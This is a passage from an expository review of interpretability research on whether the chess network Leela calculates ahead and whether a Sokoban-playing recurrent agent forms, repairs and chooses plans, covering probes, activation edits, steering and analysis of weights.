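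From this, p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success on puzzles, though some look-ahead might occasionally help. Jenner replied that these problems may be too hard for Leela, so that many of its correct first moves are lucky, natural-looking moves that it plays without representing why they win. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. Jenner predicted that on p.b.'s problems the weaker network would give the right move a fair probability, while Leela would be less confident and would often get later moves wrong. p.b. said that using a weaker network to filter the problems would have invited the objection that they had been chosen to make transformers fail.

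Later measurements by Sandmann and colleagues suggest another reason why the estimates were low. They found that Leela's estimate for a position roughly matches an average over its own possible moves:

value of a position ≈ Σ (probability of move × value after that move)

Suppose Leela gives the only winning move a 45% probability, the position after it has an 89% chance of winning, and every other move loses. The average chance of winning, weighted by the moves' probabilities, is 0.45 × 0.89, or about 40%. We would therefore expect an estimate of 40% if Leela ranked the right move first without much confidence, as Jenner predicted. On 23,601 Lichess puzzles that Leela solves, the average estimate was 63.0%. This weakens p.b.'s test, but it doesn't show look-ahead, since recognizing a pattern could also raise both the move's probability and the estimate.

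This averaging could also explain the result of Jenner's informal test with two winning attacks, in which Leela's estimate fell only when both were disrupted. If disrupting one attack shifted probability to the other, the average over moves would stay high even if the network never took the maximum of the two values.

The result about depth may be specific to composed problems. p.b. suggested that composers may give short mates more surprising first moves because they have fewer moves to work with. Lin and colleagues tested BT4, a newer Leela network, on mates from Lichess games. Without outside search, its accuracy fell from 99.6% on mates in one to 97.0%, 89.0%, 77.6% and 70.7% on mates in two, three, four and five. A search limited by the number of layers would produce such a decline. Pattern recognition would too, because long mates are rarer in games and there are more ways for them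 to go wrong.

By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. disagreed less than their opening positions suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns, but rejected the claim that the test had *ruled out* a larger role for look-ahead. They also disagreed about whether a network reaches a turning point in training, after which a general algorithm replaces stored patterns. Jenner saw no particular point at which this would happen, while p.b. thought there must be one and that Leela hasn't reached it.

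### The choice after each layer

Another way to measure the role of look-ahead is to follow Leela's choice of move through the network. Sandmann and colleagues did this layer by layer with the logit lens. They had to adapt the method because Leela rescales its activations after every layer, and its output stage is designed for activations that have gone through every rescaling. They therefore set to zero everything that later layers would add, kept the rescaling, and fed the results for all 64 squares to the output stage. They trained no new parameters, so nothing pushed the intermediate choices towards agreement with the final one.

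To measure how good these choices are, they played the versions against each other. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Network stopped after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Play improves quickly up to layer 5, hardly at all from there to layer 10, and sharply in the last few layers. The attention head that carries information back from the third move is in layer 12, where the late improvement begins, which suggests that look-ahead may contribute to it. But other computations in those layers could also explain the improvement. The middle layers might also contain useful information in a form that the output stage can't yet use.

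Leela's ranking of the moves changes a great deal from layer to layer, and in many positions different moves rank first at different layers. The overall spread of probability stays about the same. Leela therefore doesn't favor its final choice from the start and gradually assign it more probability.

### Solutions that disappear

In some puzzles, Leela ranks the right move first after a middle layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 of them on Lichess, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so that it was able to find the rest of the line.

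The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. When the researchers ran the search that Leela's training uses, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so a bad training target doesn't explain these errors.

Some of these solutions could be accidental. The early layers rank captures and checks highly, and most of the solutions are captures, checks or both, so a greedy rule could temporarily rank the right move first. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. A probe recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Patching that move's landing square again had a large effect. In 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for this test, the effect exceeded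 the 95th percentile of effects from patching a random square.

These results show that the information is present and affects the output. Whether it produced the lost solution is harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from cutting one head's link in layer 12 between the squares of the third and first moves. The researchers tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still led after layer 13. Cutting that link removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links instead. Also cutting a similar link in layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%.

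Look-ahead was thus necessary for the intermediate solution in a large minority of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, because the information can travel by other routes. In the other puzzles, heuristics may have been enough. This fits Jenner's guess, made when talking to Filan, that look-ahead probably always runs to some extent but often makes no difference because heuristics have already determined the move.

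### A late shift to safe play

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. They used the hand-written scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an old version of the engine, for properties such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

preference = Σ (probability of move × change in the score after that move)

If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is the weighted average, +11. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the last layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

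The researchers then steered the network away from this caution. The best setting changed the activations after layer 13 to reduce the network's preference for countering the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. In a similar test on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what random changes achieved.

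However, steering towards attack should help on puzzles in general, since their solutions are often sacrifices and checks. On the ordinary puzzles, the setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the total gain of 519 puzzles, these figures imply that nearly half of the new solutions had never ranked first at any layer, so steering does more than restore lost answers.

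The point at which the network loses the right move is better evidence for an override. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads have run, so only the final processing within each square removes it. Steering as early as layer 2 also helps, and about three quarters of the benefit to the right move appears in the last layer. This suggests that steering mostly weakens what the last layer does, though Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network produces its cautious play.

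The last layer improves play overall, since the full network is about 600 Elo points stronger than the version that stops before it. Preferring safe moves is probably sensible in ordinary positions, but it makes the network miss a win in the rare positions where the best move looks reckless.

### Having a procedure and acting on it

In one forgotten mate in two, Leela assigns the solution a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the link in layer 12 lowers this to 1.0%, a fall of about 1.8 in log odds. Look-ahead therefore favors the right move, but the move would need another 2.8 in log odds to reach 50%. The network has part of a procedure for finding the move, but other influences on the move's score outweigh that part.

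A network's failure on a puzzle is therefore weak evidence that it has no such procedure, which is another reason to be cautious about p.b.'s results. But finding a look-ahead mechanism doesn't show that it determines the network's moves. To learn how much look-ahead explains, researchers need to compare its influence on those moves with the influence of everything else that affects them.

The forgotten puzzles are also evidence against a fuller kind of search, in which Leela compares the positions that different moves lead to within a single forward pass. When the researchers had Leela evaluate the positions after the solution and after its chosen move, its estimates favoured the solution in 97.0% of cases. A program that compared these estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly between the two moves. If Leela carried out this search and acted on the result, these puzzles should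 be rare. It evidently doesn't do so reliably, even though it has the value function it would need.

### Tactical features in a newer network

These experiments reveal little about the units the network uses, because they test for particular squares and moves. Lin and colleagues instead started from the computations in BT4, without choosing concepts in advance. BT4 has 15 layers, like the older network, but represents each square with 1,024 numbers.

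A layer's activations mix many pieces of information in the same numbers. To separate them, the researchers used sparse decomposition, training a simpler replacement for each attention module and for each module that processes squares individually. Each replacement has 16,384 possible features but uses only about 30 at any square, and has to reproduce the original module's output from those. The replacements captured more than 60% of the variation in the original outputs, so a sizeable part of the computation may be missing from the analysis.

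Many features have a recognisable meaning. One detects an enemy knight and matched its description perfectly in the researchers' checks. Others stand for squares a bishop can reach, squares where the player's queen or rook can give mate, or squares from which the enemy queen threatens mate. The tactical descriptions are less exact. When the feature for the enemy queen's mating threats was active, there was such a threat 67% of the time, but it was active for only 10% of these threats.

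To trace what causes a move, Lin and colleagues remove each feature in turn and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects and test how these affect one another. They call the resulting network of causes for that move a reasoning pathway.

Their main example is a position in which White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The mate works because a white bishop on d3 supports the queen and a black knight on g7 blocks the black rook's defence of h7. When the researchers copied the feature for "the enemy rook covers this square" from g7 to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%, and features for a queen attack on h7 weakened. The network therefore uses information about whether Black could answer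 the capture, which is a small part of working out the capture's consequences.

Lin and colleagues also tried to explain why BT4 doesn't give the mate a higher probability. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mate's probability to 91.7%. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6%. They suggest that the pawn makes White's defence appear secure, which favours a more conservative move. This resembles the caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in the older network. But when Lin and colleagues edited later steps in the proposed explanation, the candidate moves' probabilities changed by only about two to four percentage points, so most of the 62-point jump remains unexplained.

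In another position, they traced a mate in two with the same moves as the g6 puzzle. The pathway for the knight move contains features for the pawn's defence of g6 and for a rook attack at h4, and later features carry the rook information to the g6 square. This result, from a different method and a different network, supports the earlier evidence of look-ahead.

### Whether these features are compressed candidates

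Many different boards share a feature for "the queen can mate on this square", because it doesn't depend on most of the other pieces. The feature also resembles the threats that Kees and janus suggested a network might search over. In that sense, BT4 contains the kind of compressed representation that their hypothesis predicts.

However, a heuristic could use the same features. Most of the tactical features describe what a piece can attack or capture now, which is the information p.b.'s multi-move patterns would need. Lin and colleagues' edits show that the features affect the network's choice of move, but they don't show that it compares threats, as a search over threats would.

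The enemy-queen feature misses 90% of mating threats, which is also ambiguous evidence. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network or the decomposition splits a broad concept into several narrower ones. If the network has a separate detector for each kind of mating threat, that is closer to p.b.'s account than to a general concept of mate. But if only the decomposition splits the concept, the network may have a broader representation that the method doesn't show.

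The measurements across many positions suggest that BT4 processes candidate moves side by side. For the two most likely moves in each position, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features and calculated

overlap = features in both sets ÷ features in either set

The features for the two moves overlapped by 7% on average, or about 13 shared features out of 100. Two random sets would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 1.6% in positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. The researchers also removed earlier features and measured the effect on later ones. In positions with a strong preference, the average effect was 67.1% within one move's pathway but only 1.8% between the two pathways.

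Some of this separation follows from the output stage, which scores moves by their squares, so moves on different squares depend on different information. A network made entirely of heuristics could also score its moves in parallel, using a separate set of rules for each move.

Scoring candidate moves in parallel is therefore not enough to count as search in a useful sense. Search also requires expansion, which means working out what could follow each candidate. The pathway for the knight sacrifice contains something like expansion for one move, and Cruz found signs that two lines affect the choice in the same position. But the overlap measurements don't show whether both pathways contain later moves.

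Lin and colleagues' method could test this directly on positions with two winning attacks. If BT4 searches, each first move's pathway should contain features for its own follow-up. Weakening the features for one follow-up should then lower the score of the first move that leads to it, without changing the other first move's score. The test would have to use the scores before the network turns them into probabilities. It would also need unfamiliar combinations of pieces, such as a new way to block the mate, because a network using a pair of learned patterns could pass the test on familiar ones.

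## Whether a Sokoban agent forms and revises plans

Planning is easier to look for in Sokoban than in chess. The player has no opponent, and the board shows the goals. The best-studied agent is also a recurrent network, so researchers can give it extra computation before it moves and watch how its activations change.

### Pushes with no way back

The player moves one square at a time. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, as long as the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and the level can no longer be solved unless that corner is a target.

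A push can also ruin a level while seeming to make progress. Bush and colleagues built levels around this trap. A corridor has one target at its entrance and another at its far end, with a box beside the far target. A second box sits just outside the entrance. Pushing the outside box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the box inside. To solve the level, the player has to push the outside box out of the way and enter the corridor.

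### An agent trained by reward alone

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It has three convolutional layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every square and updates that list from the square and its neighbours, using the same rule everywhere on the board. The agent makes three passes through these layers before each move, keeping the lists between passes and between moves. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so information can cross the grid quickly.

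The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Unlike Leela, it had no search results to imitate. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. In the same setup, a deep network without a loop solved 96%, an agent with a built-in simulation of future moves solved 84%, and one with a built-in tree search solved 57%.

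Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new layouts, learn from few examples and benefit from extra time to think. When they trained the agent on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on those it had trained on. For a smaller agent with one layer and one pass per move, the gap was 33.5 points.

### Thinking steps and pacing

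Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra time by holding the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Each step gave it three more passes over the unchanged board. Its success rate rose by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels that a weaker agent had failed ten times.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. The agent solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without those steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early on these levels, as it would if it fell for the corridor trap.

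The agent also sometimes gains time to compute by pacing, walking in a cycle back to where it started without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the path it would have taken after pacing for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

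They also trained versions of the agent that could stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more these agents stood still, while the total time they spent pacing or standing still stayed about the same. This suggests that most of the pacing serves to delay a decision, though some cycles may be accidental.

Neither result proves that the agent plans. The extra passes may only fill the agent's memory or let its rules correct one another, as they could in any recurrent network. If extra time improves an agent's choices for any reason, training will favour waiting before a push that the agent can't undo.

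### Reading a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the agent to see whether it met their three conditions for planning: forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on them. Their agent, another copy of Guez and colleagues' design, solved 97.3% of new levels.

They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about individual squares, and they trained probes for two of them:

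- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each probe outputs "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target and the agent will push it straight there. For the second fact, the box's square and the two squares between it and the target have the label "right", and the target has the label "never". The labels come from what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers can assign them only after the level ends.

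Each probe takes the 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square and computes a weighted sum for each of the five labels, so it has only 160 weights. A baseline probe of the same kind uses only what the raw board shows at that square. Most squares have the label "never", so the scores below are F1 scores averaged over the five labels. A probe that always predicts "never" would score poorly on this measure.

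| What the probe reads | Agent's arrival | Box's push |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3-by-3 block | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the raw board contains almost no information about where a box will go. The 3-by-3 baseline does better, but still much worse than a probe on the agent's activations. Letting the probe read a 3-by-3 block of activations adds little, so the agent seems to store information about each square at that square. An untrained copy of the network would also have been a useful control, as it was for Leela, because even random layers mix in information from neighbouring squares.

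Together, the squares' labels usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues treat this map as the agent's plan. They also tested whether the agent stores a timed list of actions, such as "left in four steps' time". Probes for the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, so the plan appears to record where things will go rather than when.

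### Watching the plan develop

If the agent builds this map by planning, the map should improve with extra computation. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and read the map after each pass. The map became a steadily better prediction of what the agent later did. In the examples they show, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they meet. Routes form even on boards from which the researchers had removed the player. On some of these boards, the finished plan later disappears, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

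Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe to examine pacing, in which the agent moves in cycles. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score for box movements was 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent wasn't pacing. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces.

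The corridor levels are a more controlled test. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them. It needed no steps for corridors 2 squares long, two steps for 10 squares and three steps for 14 squares. In examples with the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grows backward from the far end. Once the path reaches the entrance, the agent switches from a plan that leaves the first box blocking the corridor to one that moves it out of the way. If the agent needed thinking steps only to take in the board, it would have less reason to need more of them for longer corridors.

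### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues edited the map to test whether the agent uses it. They built 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box can travel to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short option. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along that route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random directions of about the same size.

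| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The clearest result is for boxes at layer 3, where random edits almost never worked. The other controls varied widely. The spread of the agent results at layer 3 implies that at least one of the five random directions made the agent take the long route in most levels, perhaps because any large disturbance along the short path can deter it. The probe's directions still did much better on average. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edits also changed the whole planned route, as expected if the agent plans with this map.

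Taufeeque and colleagues objected that these hand-made levels mostly don't require long-term planning. They ran their own edits at about 24,000 points in play on standard hard levels, trying to change the next move of a box or of the agent. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time. That rises to 82.5% if we count a case as a success when at least one of the three other directions worked without getting the box stuck. Edits to the agent's direction worked only 7.1% of the time, far below Bush and colleagues' results.

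Bush and colleagues edited the whole short route, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, which left the rest of the plan pointing in the old direction. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this contradiction explains some of their failures. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The agent may also plan its own steps mainly to suit the boxes, in which case changing one step would have little effect while the box routes stayed the same. Bush and colleagues also suggest that the agent plans the box routes first, because the map contains fewer mistakes about boxes than about the agent's own path.

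### Repairing a route or comparing routes

Bush and colleagues' evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples. In one level, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target. One of these boxes can reach only that target, and within two more passes the agent plans to push the other box elsewhere. In five other examples, the researchers add a wall across a planned route after the first move, and each time the agent plans a new route around it.

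They also tried removing a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched to the shorter route in three of the five examples they show and kept the longer one in the other two. They guess that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops looking for alternatives. The difference between adding and removing walls suggests that the agent is better at repairing a blocked route than at comparing two that work. It could still usually prefer short routes without comparing them. If routes grow from both ends and the agent keeps the first pair that meets, it will tend to find the shorter route.

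The edits that send the agent the long way don't settle this, because they impose a route instead of letting the agent choose one. An experiment on 200 corridor levels, none of which the agent solved without thinking steps, comes closer to testing evaluation. The researchers edited only the square at the corridor's entrance, so that the map showed the agent stepping onto it later. This edit often led the agent to push the first box aside and solve the level, although the researchers hadn't edited the plan for that box. The agent's choice for the box therefore depends on whether it conflicts with another part of the plan. That is a form of evaluation, although a local rule against pushing boxes onto squares the agent will need could produce the same effect.

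Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the agent holds several plans at once and picks the one with the highest value. They found neither simultaneous plans nor a separate value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't search in this way. The number of thinking steps the agent needed on a level also showed no relation to the number of positions A\* had to examine. The probe for values may have failed only because the values have a different format, which a later study of the network's weights could examine directly. There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but much less that it evaluates them.

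### During training and in other networks

If the map produces the gains from thinking time, the two should appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the map and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures rose together, but this alone is weak evidence of a connection because many abilities improve early in training. In a more specific comparison, copies whose maps improved more during the 15 extra passes also gained more levels from those passes.

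An agent doesn't seem to need recurrence to form plans. Bush and colleagues trained a network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence, and found the same two kinds of information in it. Probes for box movements improved up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth, as if the network worked out the boxes' routes before the agent's. Edits could make this agent take the long way too, though they worked best in the first block, where the probes were less accurate. In two of the four levels Bush and colleagues show, the network had a correct plan by the tenth block.

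They also trained an agent of the original design on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the player eats food while ghosts chase it. The results are preliminary, and because they come from probes, they can't show that the agent uses the information the probes find. The maze is also a grid, like Sokoban, which suits layers that store information square by square. These results leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in a less map-like task.

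*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* describes a group of language-model agents that later repeated part of the Sokoban study. They received the trained Sokoban agent and the research question, but not the findings or web access. On average they recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They were better at finding the representations than at using them to change behaviour, and they missed the two-way growth of routes. This isn't an independent replication, because Stephen Chung co-wrote both papers and the language models may have seen the original in their training data. Taufeeque and colleagues' work is a better check because they trained their own network and tested it on standard levels, though Adrià Garriga-Alonso also worked on the original study.

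## How the Sokoban network builds a plan, and out of what

Probes can read a map of planned pushes from the Sokoban agent's activations, but they don't show how the agent makes the map or chooses one route. To find out, four of the researchers from Taufeeque and colleagues' study examined the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how activations in one layer affect those in the next. They reported the results in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. The weights are the same on every level, so an explanation based on them should also apply to untested levels.

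### A map for each direction

Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of these 32 numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a board-shaped grid called a channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye.

Many channels turned out to have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. If the agent is going to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "box down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route, and a "box right" channel is active at the next two.

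| Type of channel | Number | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will go in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will go in one direction |
| Combined | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's immediate move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern the researchers could find |

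The 59 channels in the first three rows are the path channels. Together they hold the plan that the earlier probes recovered by combining many channels.

Labels assigned by eye can be wrong, so the researchers also tried to predict each channel's activations from a list of features. Five features described the current board, including where the empty targets are, and twelve described future moves. For the box-movement channels, predictions from all the features had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% for predictions from the current-board features alone. For the object channels, adding the future moves only raised the correlation from 71% to 77%. The box-movement channels therefore hold information about future moves, though the labels describe them imperfectly.

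The agent must stand above a box to push it down, so the agent-movement channels copy the route in the box channels, shifted by one square, and add a path from the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick the move at the agent's own square and spread it over the whole board, where the output stage reads it. After the move, the new picture of the board cancels the entry the agent just used.

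### How a route grows

The weights through which one channel affects another form a three-by-three grid called a kernel, which covers a square and its immediate neighbours.

Suppose a target is six squares to the right of a box, in the same row. Kernels that read the picture of the board activate a "box right" channel on the box's square, on the next few squares to its right, and on a few squares just to the left of the target. This gives the network two short pieces of a route, one at each end.

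Other kernels then extend these pieces. The forward kernel activates "box right" one square to the right of any square where it is already active, and the backward kernel does the same one square to the left. As the network applies these kernels repeatedly, the two pieces grow towards each other until they meet. This is the bidirectional growth that Bush and colleagues had seen in their probe maps.

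Turning kernels carry activation from one direction's channel to another's where a route has a corner. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it.

The extension kernels encode the fact that in Sokoban a box pushed right moves one square to the right. In that sense they are part of a transition model, which the network learned from reward alone. But a transition model also has to exclude impossible moves. On their own, the kernels would extend a route past its target or into a wall. The network prevents this by adding negative values at walls, targets and squares next to boxes. These values come from the picture of the board and from the object channels.

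Each application of a kernel extends a route by one square. The network has several copies of each direction's channel in different layers, so a route can advance several squares before each move. On a 20-by-20 level, the pieces of the route extended seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

The weights are less tidy than this description. The researchers obtained the clean patterns by averaging over many kernels. Most individual kernels don't match the ideal pattern exactly. Some, for example, are shifted by a square or cover an extra one.

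### Giving up on a dead end

The same 20-by-20 level shows how the network drops a bad route. A piece growing backward from the target reaches a junction, where a box could have arrived from above or from the left. The straight kernels are stronger, so the piece continues upward. It turns at a wall, then runs into another.

The activation at the second wall is strongly negative. Extension kernels pass on negative values just as they do positive ones, so the negative value travels back along the route towards the junction and weakens the upward branch. The leftward branch can then grow, and it eventually meets the piece coming from the box.

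The researchers tested this explanation by making the activations at the second wall positive. The network no longer abandoned the branch, and its plan went through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for cases where part of a plan next to a square with a negative value lost more than half its activation in one step. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% in channels for moves coming up soon.

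They attribute the lower figure partly to the other uses of negative values in the channels for near moves, such as suppressing rival routes and avoiding pushes that would get a box stuck. The rules against such pushes look like heuristics, so the network seems to combine a general way of pruning routes with these more specific rules.

### Two equally good routes

To see how the network chooses, the researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. At first, the path channels represent both routes with similar strength. The routes conflict at the box's square, because the agent can't push the box in both directions at once.

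To a good approximation, the network computes each channel's activation h at a square as

h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where μ is a constant, i and o are numbers between −1 and 1, and j is a number between 0 and 1. Because j multiplies i, it acts as a switch. When j is close to zero, whatever i would have contributed is lost. The formula leaves out a second store of memory that the network also has, because fixing that store at its average value lowered performance by only 21%. Fixing i, j or o at its average left the network unable to solve any level.

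The channels for different directions inhibit one another through weights like these, so a small advantage is enough to determine which direction prevails. Suppose that on each pass a direction's new strength is 1.5 times its old strength, minus the other direction's old strength. If "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, their strengths are 0.6 and 0.35 after one pass, and 0.55 and −0.075 after two, so the difference between them grows from 0.1 to more than 0.6.

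In the real network, the route that starts downward was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network did not settle on either.

This result updates the 2024 study, which found neither simultaneous plans nor a separate value for each one. The network can hold two routes at once, at least briefly, and the strength of each route's activations serves as something like its value. A probe for a separate number could easily miss this.

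### Testing the account

To test whether the network relies on what the path channels store, the researchers erased the value a channel had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute the channel from a single observation of the board. This removes the channel's memory but keeps its immediate response.

| Channels without memory | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
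| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels erased, since erasing 59 could do more damage than erasing 37 regardless of what they contained. With equal numbers, erasing the path channels still did about four times as much damage. The other channels could still be important. A channel that marks the targets loses little when its memory is erased, because the targets are still visible on the board.

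The researchers also edited the channels at 10,000 points in play to change the agent's next move. They counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative moves.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | about 99% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the agent | 20.7% |

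The near-perfect score for the next-action channels is weak evidence of planning, because by that point the network has already made its decision. The box-movement channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The channels for the agent's own movements did clearly better than the probe, but they still succeeded only about half the time, partly because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box and these channels have no influence.

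An account of the weights should also predict how to change the network's abilities. The agent trained on 10-by-10 boards and fails on some much larger ones. The researchers found that it failed on a 40-by-40 level because the activations fade as a route gets longer, so the plan can't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. They therefore multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state, which include the extension kernels, and the network then solved the level.

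The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the multiplier as 1.4. An appendix gives it as 1.2 and describes 1.4 as too high, with the plan stuck in a loop and the activations changing chaotically. A simple calculation shows why 1.4 might cause trouble. Suppose a route normally keeps 80% of its strength with each additional square, so that 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal grows with distance and a wrong route could sustain itself.

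The same treatment also let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 for the original network. On all these larger boards, a small probe replaced the network's output stage, which only accepts the original board size.

The network's success on large boards supports the idea that it builds routes by extending them repeatedly, and that routes fail because they fade. It is weaker evidence for the role of particular kernels, because the researchers scaled many other weights at the same time. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

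These findings came from one trained network, so the researchers trained four more from different random starting points. They sorted the hundreds of channels automatically by how well each one predicted later moves, rather than labelling them by hand. All four networks had path channels and extension kernels. The network's design may explain much of this agreement, since layers that update every square from its neighbours are well suited to growing routes one square at a time, and another kind of network might learn something different.

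The explanation is also incomplete. The agent sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, switches to a second, and returns to the first, which saves walking, but the researchers can't say how it decides when to switch. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan it picks.

### What the network searches over

A literal state in Sokoban is a complete arrangement of the boxes and the agent. On a board with 64 open squares and four boxes, the number of arrangements is

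(ways to place 4 boxes on 64 squares) × (squares left for the agent) = 635,376 × 60 = 38,122,560

Real levels have fewer, because they contain inner walls, and a good search program would visit only a small fraction of them.

The map in the box-movement channels has one entry for each square and direction, or 64 × 4 = 256 entries. Each entry records how strongly the plan involves pushing a box from that square in that direction. The network updates all the entries in parallel and stores copies of each in several channels.

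The map compresses the space of plans, not the description of a board. About 25 bits are enough to identify one of 38 million arrangements, which is far fewer than 256. But suppose a plan pushes each of the four boxes five times. There are about 11.7 billion orders for those 20 pushes, including impossible ones. Each order passes through a different sequence of boards, yet all of them produce the same map.

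Because the map merges so many plans, it doesn't record which box a push belongs to, or where the other boxes will be when the push happens. Suppose one box's route runs through a square where a second box now stands. The route works only if the second box leaves first, but the map's entries are the same whether it does or not. The four-room code lost the same kind of distinction when it left out the key.

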